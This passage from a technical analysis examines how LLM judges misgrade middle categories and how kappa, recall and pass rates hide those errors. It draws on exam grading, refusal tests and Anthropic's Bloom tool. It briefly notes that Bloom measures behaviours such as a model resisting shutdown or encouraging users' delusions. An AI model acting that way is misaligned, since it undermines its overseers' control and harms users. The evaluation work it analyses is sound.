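| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Examiner A thought the omission made the reasoning nearly worthless, while B and C saw a gap in otherwise good reasoning. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all named the missing section in their explanations for all three answers, so the remaining disagreement was about how serious the omission was.

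Most judges graded closer to B and C. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count 22 of the 26 as in or near the majority's range because they averaged at least 5 on these answers. Of those 22, 16 averaged between 6 and 8, where the marks of B and C lie, while four were lower and two were higher. Of the other four judges, three averaged between 3 and 5, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A.

The three best-known judges gave the first answer 5.5 or 6, the marks for "acceptable" reasoning. No examiner had put it in that category, and the examiners' average mark was 5.3. So a middle mark can look like a compromise between two readings that both place the answer outside the middle.

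How accurate a judge appears depends on which examiner's marks are used as the reference labels. On these three answers, Claude 4.6 Opus differed from B by 0.7 points on average and from A by 4.7, so it looks accurate against B's marks and far too lenient against A's.

Agreement among the judges doesn't help to decide who is right, because judges that share a reading will agree whether or not it is the best one. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.77 for the three judges and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73, so almost all of the difference came from this one omission.

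Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing the judge that agrees best with a panel tends to build in the majority's reading. The evidence is thin, because the dispute concerns three answers and the "minority" is one person. The researchers also deliberately didn't have the examiners compare notes beforehand, because benchmarks often rely on experts who haven't done so. A short discussion of the omission might have settled the matter or led the examiners to write the missing rule.

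### When several ratings can be right

The calculation about the olympiad proofs assumed that every item has one right mark. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. The paper uses *rating indeterminacy* to mean that the criteria can be read in more than one way, so a rater could consider several ratings correct. Most studies still require raters to choose one.

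A forced choice discards the other labels a rater would have accepted, which can lead a researcher to choose the wrong judge. Suppose a company wants to block every chatbot reply that people could reasonably call toxic. It tests two judges on 100 plainly harmless replies and 100 sarcastic ones. People would accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" for the sarcastic replies, but they pick "not toxic" when they have to choose.

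- Judge 1 would also accept either label for the sarcastic replies, but picks "toxic" when it has to choose. It labels the harmless ones correctly.
- Judge 2 considers the sarcastic replies plainly "not toxic", and it mislabels 10 of the harmless ones as toxic.

Judge 1 matches the human labels on 100 of the 200 replies and judge 2 matches them on 190, so the company would choose judge 2. But if the company asked each judge for every label that could reasonably apply, judge 1 would flag all 100 sarcastic replies, as the company wants. Judge 2 would flag none of them and would wrongly flag 10 harmless replies.

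Guerdan and colleagues looked for this problem in 11 rating tasks, on qualities such as toxicity, factual consistency and fluency, with nine commercial LLMs as judges. They asked the LLMs for a single rating and, separately, for every rating that could apply, and repeated each request ten times per item. The existing human data contained only single ratings, so the researchers simulated a range of rates at which people who had chosen the negative rating, such as "inconsistent", would also have accepted the positive one.

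They then picked the best judge by each of several measures of agreement with people, and tested how well the chosen judges decided which outputs to filter and estimated what share of outputs have some property. Judges picked by agreement on single ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges picked by comparing sets of acceptable ratings.

One reason is that LLMs differ widely in how they choose a single rating when they find more than one acceptable. When judges gave a summary the negative rating for fluency, the chance that they would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 10% for one LLM to 53% for another. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one common measure of agreement, but Claude gave a better estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

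Some single-rating measures were much better than others. One measure compares the whole spread of human ratings with the judge's, not just the most common rating. It did almost as well as the response sets until the simulated chance of a second acceptable rating reached 20% to 30%. When the researchers assumed they had both kinds of rating for just 100 items, they recovered nearly all of the benefit.

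The 31% figure is a worst case that depends on simulated human ratings. The study shows that forced choices can lead to a bad selection, and that LLMs differ in the way that would cause one. How often people would accept a second rating on these tasks is still unknown.

### Partial compliance in safety tests

AI safety tests often have a middle category of this kind. To test refusals, researchers send a model harmful requests and have a judge decide whether each reply refuses or complies. Some replies do a bit of both. A model might decline to give instructions but explain the general method, or start to help but leave out the crucial steps. Deciding how much such a reply would help someone requires judgment and may require specialist knowledge.

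Researchers can report partial compliance as its own category, count it as compliance or count it as refusal. The choice can reverse a comparison between models. In an invented example with 100 harmful requests, Model X refuses 60, partly complies with 5 and fully complies with 35, while Model Y refuses 50, partly complies with 35 and fully complies with 15. Model Y complies more often if partial compliance counts as compliance (50 requests to 40), but Model X does if it counts as refusal (35 to 15).

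| Treatment of partial compliance | Refusal rate, model X | Refusal rate, model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Own category | 60% (and 5% partial) | 50% (and 35% partial) |
| Counted as compliance | 60% | 50% |
| Counted as refusal | 65% | 85% |

Model X looks safer if partial compliance counts as compliance, but model Y looks much safer if it counts as refusal. Unless partial compliance has its own category, readers can't see that the comparison depends on 35 ambiguous replies.

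Even then, the judge has to use the category. If it labelled all 35 of Y's partial replies as refusals, the report would show an 85% refusal rate for Y and no partial compliance. Partial compliance would be counted as refusal without the researchers having decided to count it that way.

A cutoff on a numerical scale has a similar effect. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that tests how often a model shows a given behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging a user's delusions. The tool generates scenarios that might bring out the behaviour and runs each one as a conversation with the model. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it contains. The main metric, the *elicitation rate*, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, so a 6 counts the same as a 1.

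In one of Bloom's own tests, a model was instructed to show a quirk called contextual optimism. According to the summary that Bloom generated, 60% of the transcripts scored 1 to 3 and 24% scored 7 to 9. If none scored 10, the elicitation rate was 24% with the cutoff at 7. A cutoff of 4 would also be valid, and it would raise the rate to 40% by including the 16% of transcripts that scored 4 to 6.

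### How well Bloom's judge matches people

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and comparing their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the transcripts most similarly to the researchers, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. When the researchers grouped the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scores most consistently in the low and high groups.

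There are several reasons to be careful with this result.

- **Sample size.** With 40 transcripts, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% margin that runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92, and each group contains only a small number of transcripts.
- **Tuning.** The researchers refined their prompts by looking at the failures of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they say that this probably helped those two models.
- **Choice of transcripts.** They picked transcripts from across the range of scores. This makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be on a set in which most scores are similar.
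- **Ranking.** Spearman correlation ignores cut points, so it can't reveal a judge that is lenient or severe throughout.

Gupta and colleagues mainly use a cutoff between 6 and 7, so their elicitation rate is quite sensitive to errors in the medium group, where agreement was weaker. A transcript that people would score 5 or 6 counts toward the rate if the judge gives it a 7. They argue that agreement at the extremes matters most because they use a cutoff. That holds for transcripts that score 1 or 10, which a small error won't move across the cutoff, but not for transcripts close to it.

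In a few cases, Opus 4.1 put a transcript in the low group and the human score put it in the high group, or the other way round. The researchers found no systematic cause, though some of these transcripts were very technical and others involved behaviour that people could interpret in different ways. Weaker agreement in the medium group doesn't by itself show that medium transcripts are ambiguous, because that group is the only one next to two others.

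Another of Bloom's results looks like evidence of unclear middle cases but mostly isn't. The researchers ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that the scores varied most for scenarios with average scores in the middle of the scale. A bounded scale partly forces this pattern. Scores between 1 and 10 can average 1 only if all of them are 1, which leaves no room for variation. In general, if the average is *m*, the standard deviation can be at most

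√((*m* − 1)(10 − *m*)).

This limit is 0 for an average of 1, 2.8 for an average of 2, and 4.5 for an average of 5.5, and it falls symmetrically towards 10. So scenarios near the ends must have fairly consistent scores. Scenarios in the middle could also have consistent scores, since five scores of 5 would have a standard deviation of zero. The variation in the middle is therefore a real finding about the scenarios.

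However, it shows that the tested model behaves differently from one run to the next. Each run is a new conversation, and small differences can change the model's behavior. A scenario with scores of 1, 1, 1, 10 and 10 averages 4.6, yet every transcript could be a clear case.

### How much of the error belongs to the judge

For strong judges on the Thai exam, human ambiguity could explain most of the errors in the middle categories. On the 12 answers that the examiners didn't dispute, the marks of Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro differed from an examiner's by 1.1 points on average, the same as the average difference between two examiners. Nearly all of these judges' remaining error could therefore be ordinary disagreement between competent graders.

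Ambiguity can't explain why two other judges in the same study did so much worse than the rest, since every judge faced the same ambiguity. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, including one that all three examiners gave a 9. GPT-5.4 Mini's explanations described the reasoning in the disputed answers as wrong or incomplete, but it still put them in the category for good reasoning. Its marks for the 15 answers had a correlation of −0.21 with examiner B's, while examiner A's had a correlation of 0.61 with B's despite their disagreements.

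Repeated scoring points the same way. Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times. The Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, hardly ever changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also document judges that contradict their own earlier ratings across a range of text-generation tasks. A judge might waver because two scores are both defensible, but then one would expect the wavering to depend mainly on the transcript, and here it depended heavily on the judge. (Consistency isn't accuracy, of course. Haiku's two marks might be very repeatable.)

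On the ELLIPSE essays, the model and the task both caused a lot of error. Raising Jev's scores by one level removed about 37 percentage points of error, and the remaining errors were about as common as disagreements between two human raters. A formula can separate the two sources of error.

Human disagreement seems to explain the smaller part of ProofAutoGrader's errors in the two middle categories, where it recognised only 15% of the proofs. If experts give the right mark about three times in four, as the agreement on the olympiad proofs suggests, even a perfect judge would match the reference labels only about 75% of the time. That estimate comes from different proofs and from the whole scale, so it could be well off for the middle categories. But human disagreement alone could explain a recall of 15% only if the estimate were far too high.

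The direction of the errors helps less here than it did in separating noise from misplaced cut points. Judges can all resolve the same ambiguity in the same direction, as most did with the missing section of Thai law, so ambiguity doesn't always scatter errors both ways. If examiner A had supplied the reference labels, their grades would have looked exactly like the result of a lenient cut point.

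To help separate the explanations, researchers could have a second expert label a sample of the items that the judge got wrong and a sample that it got right, without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. If the experts disagree mainly on the items that the judge got wrong, ambiguity is a plausible cause. If they agree on those items as often as on the rest, the judge has misgraded cases that people find clear.

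## How boundary errors are measured

A second expert's labels are useful only if someone has noticed a problem with the judge. But the usual summary scores can make a judge look reliable even when it misgrades most middle items.

### A high score with a failing middle

Suppose a judge grades 100 items on a three-level scale. The counts below are averages over many such sets, so some aren't whole numbers.

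| Reference label | Judge: low | Judge: middle | Judge: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Middle | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| High | 0.8 | 3.2 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 43.8 | 12.4 | 43.8 | 100 |

The judge's accuracy is 78%, and 98.4% of its labels are within one category of the reference label. But it labels only 6 of the 20 middle items correctly. This 30% recall is slightly below the 33% expected from picking labels at random.

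Agreement within one category can't reveal this problem, because every error on a middle item of a three-level scale is adjacent.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is stricter, but not by much. Its formula is

κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*Oᵢⱼ* / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*Eᵢⱼ*.

Here *Oᵢⱼ* is the number of items from reference category *i* that the judge puts in category *j*. *Eᵢⱼ* is the number expected if the judge assigned the same total of each label without looking at the items. It equals the row total times the column total, divided by the number of items. An error of two categories counts four times as much as an error of one.

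1. The judge makes 20.4 one-step errors and 1.6 two-step errors, so its weighted disagreement is 20.4 + 4 × 1.6 = 26.8.
2. Chance would put 40 × 12.4/100 = 4.96 low items in the middle category and 20 × 43.8/100 = 8.76 middle items in the low one. With the same again at the high end, that makes 27.44 one-step errors.
3. Chance would also confuse low with high 2 × 40 × 43.8/100 = 35.04 times, which counts as 140.16. The expected disagreement is therefore 27.44 + 140.16 = 167.6.
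4. QWK is 1 − 26.8/167.6 = 0.84.

This is an excellent result by the usual conventions. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) cites thresholds of 0.70 for acceptable agreement and 0.80 for strong agreement. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) uses a scale on which 0.80 or more is "almost perfect", though it warns that QWK depends on how common each score is.

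Confusing low with high accounts for 84% of the disagreement QWK expects by chance, so a judge can get a high QWK just by telling the two ends apart. The next table keeps the judge's grades for low and high items fixed and changes only how many middle items it recognises, with its errors on those items split evenly between low and high. Linear kappa gives a two-step error twice the weight of a one-step error, compared with four times in QWK, and unweighted kappa counts all errors equally. The last row merges low and high into one category, so it measures only how well the judge identifies middle items.

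| Measure | 0 of 20 recognised | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 78% | 92% |
| Within one category | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Kappa, middle against the rest | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.82 |

A judge that gets every middle item wrong still has "strong" agreement by QWK.

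Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, proved that QWK sometimes doesn't depend at all on how many middle items two raters agree on. This happens when the scale has an odd number of categories and one rater's totals are symmetric, as they are here with 40 low and 40 high items. If we add 80 middle items to the example and the judge grades them all correctly, its middle recall rises from 30% to 86%, but its QWK does not change.

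Warrens recommends linear weights instead, and *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (2025) cites two analyses that found linear kappa the best overall measure for ordered categories. In the example with the extra items, linear kappa rises from 0.76 to 0.82. It's a better single number, but a reader who saw 0.76 wouldn't suspect a problem in the middle category either. The reader also can't apply the QWK thresholds to it. In *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, Warrens (2013) showed that on three-level scales unweighted kappa is nearly always the lowest and quadratic kappa the highest, with linear kappa between them, so each would need its own guidelines.

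### The same scores with the opposite errors

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) provides a real confusion matrix to compare with the invented one. The study used a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and then grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Accuracy was 77.8%, and the model placed all but two essays within one category of the reference label.

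Those two percentages are close to the invented judge's, but the pattern of errors is reversed. Recall was 85% for medium essays, 73% for high ones and only 58% for low ones, because this judge rates too many essays as medium.

QWK was 0.70, well below the invented judge's 0.84, even though this judge's errors were slightly smaller on average (0.22 squared steps per item against 0.27). QWK was lower because 54% of the essays were medium. When most items belong to one category, even random labels produce little disagreement, so the same errors lower QWK more.

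The effect is large enough to distort comparisons within the study. The judge was about equally accurate on essays by German speakers (76.5%) and Arabic speakers (76.1%), but QWK was 0.53 for the German speakers and 0.69 for the Arabic speakers. Only 1.4% of the German speakers' essays were low, against 27% of the Arabic speakers'. Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, likewise found that class imbalance, dataset size and score range can make QWK unstable or misleading.

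Unlike a correlation, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) falls when a judge is lenient or severe throughout. In the single-turn proof-grading test by Mahdavi and colleagues, the judge's marks on the MathArena proofs had a correlation of 0.67 with the human marks but a QWK of 0.36.

### Recall, precision and margins of error

The simplest way to detect poor grading in the middle categories is to report recall for each category, with a confidence interval. Middle categories are often rare, so their intervals tend to be wide. If a judge recognises 6 of 20 middle items and 36 of 40 low items, the 95% intervals are about 15% to 52% and 77% to 96%. These results show that the judge does worse on middle items than on low ones, but not that it does worse than random guessing on the middle items. Even 60 of 200 middle items would be too few to show that, since the interval would be 24% to 37%.

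These intervals assume the items are independent. If a judge applies several criteria to each answer, one misreading can cause several errors at once. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend estimating the margin by repeatedly resampling whole answers with all their verdicts, instead of single verdicts.

Recall should be reported with precision, because a judge can raise its recall on a category just by using that label more often. The TOEFL judge labeled 60% of the essays medium, which partly explains its 85% recall for that category. Its precision for the label was 77%. The invented judge rarely uses the middle label, and it's right only 48% of the time when it does.

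Precision also changes with prevalence, even if recall stays the same. If 60 of the 100 invented items were in the middle category and 20 at each end, the same judge's precision for the middle label would be 85%, though it would be no better at recognising middle items.

### Agreement at each cut

Another approach is to treat each cut point as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate kappa for each one. On the relevance scale from 0 to 3, the splits are 0 versus 1–3, 0–1 versus 2–3, and 0–2 versus 3.

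Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Judging the Judges* for the LLMJudge challenge, in which eight teams submitted 42 sets of LLM labels for the same 4,423 query-passage pairs. The table shows four of the submissions. The kappas are unweighted.

| Grader | Four grades | 0 / 1–3 | 0–1 / 2–3 | 0–2 / 3 | Labels given (0, 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | – | – | – | – | 2005, 1233, 808, 377 |
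| UMBRELA, GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 2335, 1231, 608, 249 |
| RMIT, Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 2154, 243, 1581, 443 |
| NIST, Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1115, 2092, 1216, 0 |
| TREMA, question-based | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3122, 1211, 0, 90 |

The top cut had the lowest kappa in 40 of the 42 submissions. The NIST judge, for example, never gave a 3, so its kappa at that cut is zero. Yet its labels ranked search systems in nearly the same order as the human labels did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for UMBRELA.

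For the best judges, though, the drop at the top may just reflect how rare the top grade is. Suppose that the human grade and the judge's grade are two noisy readings of the same quality, with a correlation of 0.6, and that both graders use each label equally often. Kappa would then be about 0.41 at the lowest cut, which divides the passages almost in half, and about 0.31 at the highest, which only 8.5% of them pass. UMBRELA's figures are 0.42 and 0.31. So its lower kappa at the top doesn't show that it is worse at judging excellent passages. (Its recall there is still poor. The kappa and the label counts together imply that it gave a 3 to 113 of the 377 passages that deserved one.)

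Agreement at each cut can reveal a cut point that a judge has misplaced or never uses, but it can miss a collapsed middle category. The RMIT judge's agreement was almost the same as UMBRELA's at all three cuts. But the RMIT judge gave grade 1 to only 243 passages, while the assessors gave it to 1,233, so its recall on grade 1 can't be above 20%. This may be because the judge first filtered out passages it considered irrelevant, and a passage that is related to the query but doesn't answer it could easily be removed at that step.

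The 100-item example shows why agreement can look good at each cut. When the judge calls a middle item low, that counts as an error at the lower cut but not at the upper one, and many clear cases offset the errors at each cut. Kappa is 0.76 at both cuts, but 0.26 when the middle category is compared with the other two combined. Warrens advises against this comparison on ordered scales because it merges the two categories that are furthest apart. That makes it a poor guide to overall agreement, but it is the comparison needed to test whether a judge can recognise the middle category.

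The label counts also show when an error comes from something other than the model. The TREMA judge graded from 0 to 5 how well each passage answered each of ten questions, and a fixed rule converted the second-highest of those grades to a relevance label. The rule turned a 5 into a 3, a 4 into a 1 and everything else into a 0, so no passage could get a 2.

The choice of coefficient also affects these comparisons. Rahmani and colleagues report agreement on the same splits using both Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa. For yes-or-no splits, the two are nearly equal (0.413 and 0.416 for UMBRELA at the lowest cut). On all four grades, UMBRELA has an alpha of 0.49 and a kappa of 0.29, apparently because this alpha gives partial credit for near misses. Someone who compared the four-grade alpha with the kappas for the splits would wrongly conclude that the judge is better at the harder task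 of assigning four grades.

### Sampling near the cut points

None of these measures tests claim (c), that errors concentrate near cut points, because they don't use an item's position within its category. The TOEFL raters' averaged scores did include this information, since they went up in half points, with 2.0 counted as low and 2.5 as medium. But the public dataset contains only the three bands, so there is no way to tell whether most of the 562 low essays that the judge called medium had scored 2.0 or 1.0.

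If finer scores are available, the best test is to compare the judge's error rate on items just above and below each category boundary with its error rate on items well inside each category. The finer scores should come from people, because the items the judge scores near a boundary may not be the ones people score there.

A random sample usually contains too few borderline items to compare the judge's error rate on them with its error rate on other items. Suppose 20% of items are borderline, and the judge misgrades 40% of those and 5% of the rest. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 20 borderline items. Sampling 50 of each kind makes the comparison more precise, but it raises the error rate in the sample to 22.5%, which overstates the judge's overall error rate. To recover the true overall rate, the researcher has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all items: 0.2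 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

### Abstentions and other choices to report

Letting a judge answer "cannot assess" can make its grading of middle items look better than it is. If the judge in the 100-item example had declined to grade the 14 middle items it got wrong, and the researcher had excluded them, its accuracy would have risen from 78% to 91% and its middle recall from 30% to 100%. Both figures would be correct for the items it graded, but it would have graded only 6 of the 20 middle items.

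Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example with 100 verdicts on whether answers meet a criterion, in which the human and the judge each use "cannot assess" 20 times.

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Verdicts counted | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count as "unmet" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep as a third category | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

They argue that none of the three is the one correct way to clean the data, because each measures something different. Leaving out abstentions measures how well the judge does when both sides give a verdict, so the result should be reported with the share of items covered. On a graded scale, that share is best given for each category, since a judge may well abstain most often in the middle.

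For ordered scores, Rao and Callison-Burch prefer weighted kappa, or another measure that takes order into account, over rank correlations. Their mathematical results concern yes-or-no verdicts, so this advice is brief. The example above shows that weighted kappa alone isn't enough. A report should at least state the weights and the recall for each category.

They also ask researchers to state how they combined results from several criteria. Suppose a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on an easy criterion that 80% of answers meet and 0.2 on a hard one that 5% meet. Pooling all the verdicts gives about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. A pooled score can hide poor agreement on a hard criterion, just as it can on a rare middle category.

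### Dividing the errors between judge and task

Xu and colleagues go further and try to estimate how much of a judge's error comes from ambiguity in the task. They first separate "boundary ambiguity" (one-step errors) from "conceptual misidentification" (larger ones). Then they have people who didn't help to set the reference labels grade a sample with the same instructions as the judge. If *h* is the share of items on which these people make a one-step error and *m* is the judge's share, the method attributes this much of the judge's error to the task:

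*m* × *h*/(*h* + *m*).

The method attributes the remaining errors to the judge. With *h* = 10% and *m* = 30%, the task accounts for 7.5 percentage points and the judge for 22.5. The method splits larger errors the same way, using their own rates.

Xu and colleagues tried this on four education tasks: classifying learning objectives (six levels), classifying tutors' teaching moves (four), rating how far teachers build on what a student says (three), and rating the grammar of sentences by language learners (four). GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 each labelled 150 items per task, and two graduate students labelled up to 40 of them. GPT-5 was more accurate on all four tasks. The errors attributed to the task changed by less than 1% between the two models and hardly changed with different prompts. The researchers conclude that better models and prompts reduce the judge's own errors but not those that come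 from ambiguity.

This stability is partly built into the formula, as the following figures for *h* = 10% show.

| Judge's one-step error rate | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.0 points | 32.0 points |
| 30% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 20% | 6.7 points | 13.3 points |
| 10% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

When the judge's error rate falls from 40% to 30%, the part the formula attributes to the task falls by only half a point, whatever caused the errors that disappeared. The formula would therefore give a nearly constant figure for the task even if none of the judge's errors came from ambiguity.

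The last row also shows that the method ignores which items people and the judge misgrade. Whenever their error rates are equal, it attributes exactly half of the judge's error to the task, whether they misgrade the same items, which would be good evidence of ambiguity, or completely different ones, which would be evidence against it.

The human error rate is also uncertain because the main results use only 20 items per task. If the two students together made 6 one-step errors in 40 ratings, their error rate would be 15%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 29% even if all the ratings were independent. For a judge with a 30% error rate, the task's share could then be from a fifth to a half.

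Sorting errors by size causes trouble too, because the number of levels affects how many errors are one step off. If someone labelled items at random, with equal numbers in each category, 67% of the errors would be one-step on a three-level scale, 50% on a four-level scale and 33% on a six-level scale. So the three-level task would tend to show more "boundary ambiguity" than the six-level one even if its boundaries were equally clear. (For the teaching moves, it isn't obvious that the categories have an order at all.)

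The method is least reliable for a judge that avoids the middle label. In the version of the 100-item example where the judge gives no middle item the middle label, 94% of its errors are off by one step and so count as boundary ambiguity. Xu and colleagues suggest adding examples near the boundaries when most errors are of this kind, but that may not help a judge that avoids the label.

Sorting the errors may still be useful in practice. The three-level task had the lowest human accuracy, mostly because of one-step errors, and its prompts improved substantially with 200 labelled examples. Better prompts helped very little on the teaching moves, where larger errors dominated. Xu and colleagues would expect this pattern, but the comparison covers only two tasks, which differ in many other ways.

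A better test of ambiguity would compare the same labels item by item. Suppose a person and a judge each misgrade 20 of 100 items. If their errors were unrelated, they would misgrade about 4 of the same items. If they misgrade 15 of the same items, those items are probably hard for people and judges alike, or the reference labels are wrong.

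## What happens when judge labels are used as ground truth

Researchers usually combine a judge's labels to report what share of answers falls into each category, which model has the higher average, or how many answers pass. Some errors cancel out in these figures and others add up, so a judge's accuracy on single items is a poor guide to how far off the figures will be.

### Category shares

Suppose that 50% of the answers in a large set are low, 30% are middle and 20% are high, and that a judge labels them at these rates:

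| True category | Judge: low | Judge: middle | Judge: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Middle | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| High | 2% | 8% | 90% |

We call this the *balanced judge* because it grades middle answers too low about as often as too high. The share it reports for a category is the average of the rows' entries for that category, weighted by the true shares. For the middle category, that is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.191.

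| | Low | Middle | High | Mean score (0, 1 or 2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.70 |
| Reported | 54.4% | 19.1% | 26.5% | 0.72 |

The middle category's share falls by more than a third, but the mean score hardly changes, so a researcher who compared only the mean with human scores would miss the error.

The judge also distorts changes over time. If 10% of the answers improved from low to middle, the share it labels middle would rise by only 3.7 percentage points, and the share it labels high would rise by 2.3 points even though no answer had become high.

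Whether a judge overstates or understates a category's share depends on how common the category is. The balanced judge reports a middle share of 8% plus 0.37 times the true share, so it overstates the share when the true value is below about 13% and understates it when the true value is higher. If 5% of answers were middle, it would report 9.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows the same effect for yes-or-no verdicts. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones will overstate a model's accuracy if the true accuracy is below 75% and understate it if it is above.

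### Model rankings

An *upward judge* would label low and high answers exactly as the balanced judge does, but would label middle answers as low 10% of the time, middle 40% and high 50%. Its recall on the middle category would be 40%, close to the balanced judge's 45%.

Both judges grade two models. Model A gives only middle answers, while 35% of model B's answers are low and 65% are high.

| Mean score | Model A | Model B |
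|---|---|---|
| True | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Balanced judge | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| Upward judge | 1.40 | 1.26 |

The upward judge reverses the order. On average, both judges give a low answer 0.12 points and a high one 1.88. The balanced judge places a middle answer nearly halfway between them, as it should, but the upward judge places it 73% of the way up. As a result, 100 extra middle answers count as much as 73 extra high ones, when they should count as much as 50.

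At that exchange rate, the upward judge will score the worse model higher when that model has 100 more middle answers than its rival and the rival has between 50 and 73 more high ones. This can also happen with models less odd than A and B. A model with 30% low, 50% middle and 20% high answers has a true mean of 0.90, and a second model with 37%, 30% and 33% has a true mean of 0.96. The upward judge scores the first model higher, at 1.11 to 1.08.

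Judge labels cannot reverse the order of two models if one has at least as many high answers as the other and no more low ones, provided that the judge grades both models the same way and its average score rises from each category to the next. Systems of clearly different quality often differ in this way, which may partly explain why UMBRELA's rankings of search systems are stable.

### Pass rates

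Using a cutoff to turn grades into pass or fail removes the middle category from the report, but the judge's errors on middle answers still affect the pass rate. If only high answers pass, the judge that errs upward gives model A a pass rate of 50%, when the true rate is zero.

The same judge can overstate the pass rate at one cutoff and understate it at another. In the set with 50% low, 30% middle and 20% high answers, the balanced judge gives a pass rate of 26.5% if only high answers pass, when the true rate is 20%. If middle answers pass too, it gives 45.6%, when the true rate is 50%.

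Pass rates can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose that only high answers pass, and the upward judge grades these two models:

| | Low | Middle | High (true pass rate) | Judged pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80% | 0% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Model D | 20% | 70% | 10% | 44.4% |

Model D has half as many answers that should pass as model C but looks more than twice as good, because the judge wrongly passes half of model D's many middle answers. This can happen with any cutoff above a middle category that contains many answers, including Bloom's threshold of 7 out of 10.

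### What judge labels can establish on their own

All of these calculations assume that the researcher knows the judge's error rates. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, asked whether a researcher who has only the judge's labels can still work out the true order of the models. They allowed for unlimited data, so chance plays no part, and made two assumptions about the judge:

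- **Constancy.** The judge has the same confusion matrix for every model it grades.
- **Monotonicity.** The better an answer truly is, the less likely the judge is to give it the lowest score.

On a two-level scale, these assumptions are provably enough to recover the order of the models. This holds even if a judge may treat its own answers differently from other models' answers, provided there are at least two judges and four models. On a scale with three or more levels, even under these assumptions, the order of some models can't be recovered from judge labels, either by mean score or by the share of answers in a category, no matter how many labels or judges are used.

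The proof is geometric. With two levels, we can place each model on a line by the share of its answers that the judge calls high. The judge's two rows, one for truly low answers and one for truly high answers, are also points on this line. Every model lies between them because its reported shares are an average of the two rows, weighted by its true shares. The model closer to the "truly high" point has more truly high answers, so the researcher can rank the models without knowing where the two end points are.

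With three levels, a model's label shares can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for "all labelled low", "all labelled middle" and "all labelled high". The judge's label shares for truly low, truly middle and truly high answers form the corners of a smaller triangle, which contains all the models. A model's true share of low answers is proportional to its distance from the side joining the smaller triangle's middle and high corners. Comparing two models on that share therefore requires knowing the side's slope. But the labels give only the models' positions, which many different triangles could enclose, and tilting the side can change which model is farther from it. Comparing models by mean score has the same problem.

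In the example of models A and B, the second column gives the shares that the upward judge reports, in the order low, middle, high. The other two columns give different explanations for those shares.

| | Reported shares | If this is the upward judge | If the judge makes no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10%, 40%, 50% | All middle, mean 1.00 | As reported, mean 1.40 |
| Model B | 32.8%, 8%, 59.2% | 35% low, 65% high, mean 1.30 | As reported, mean 1.26 |

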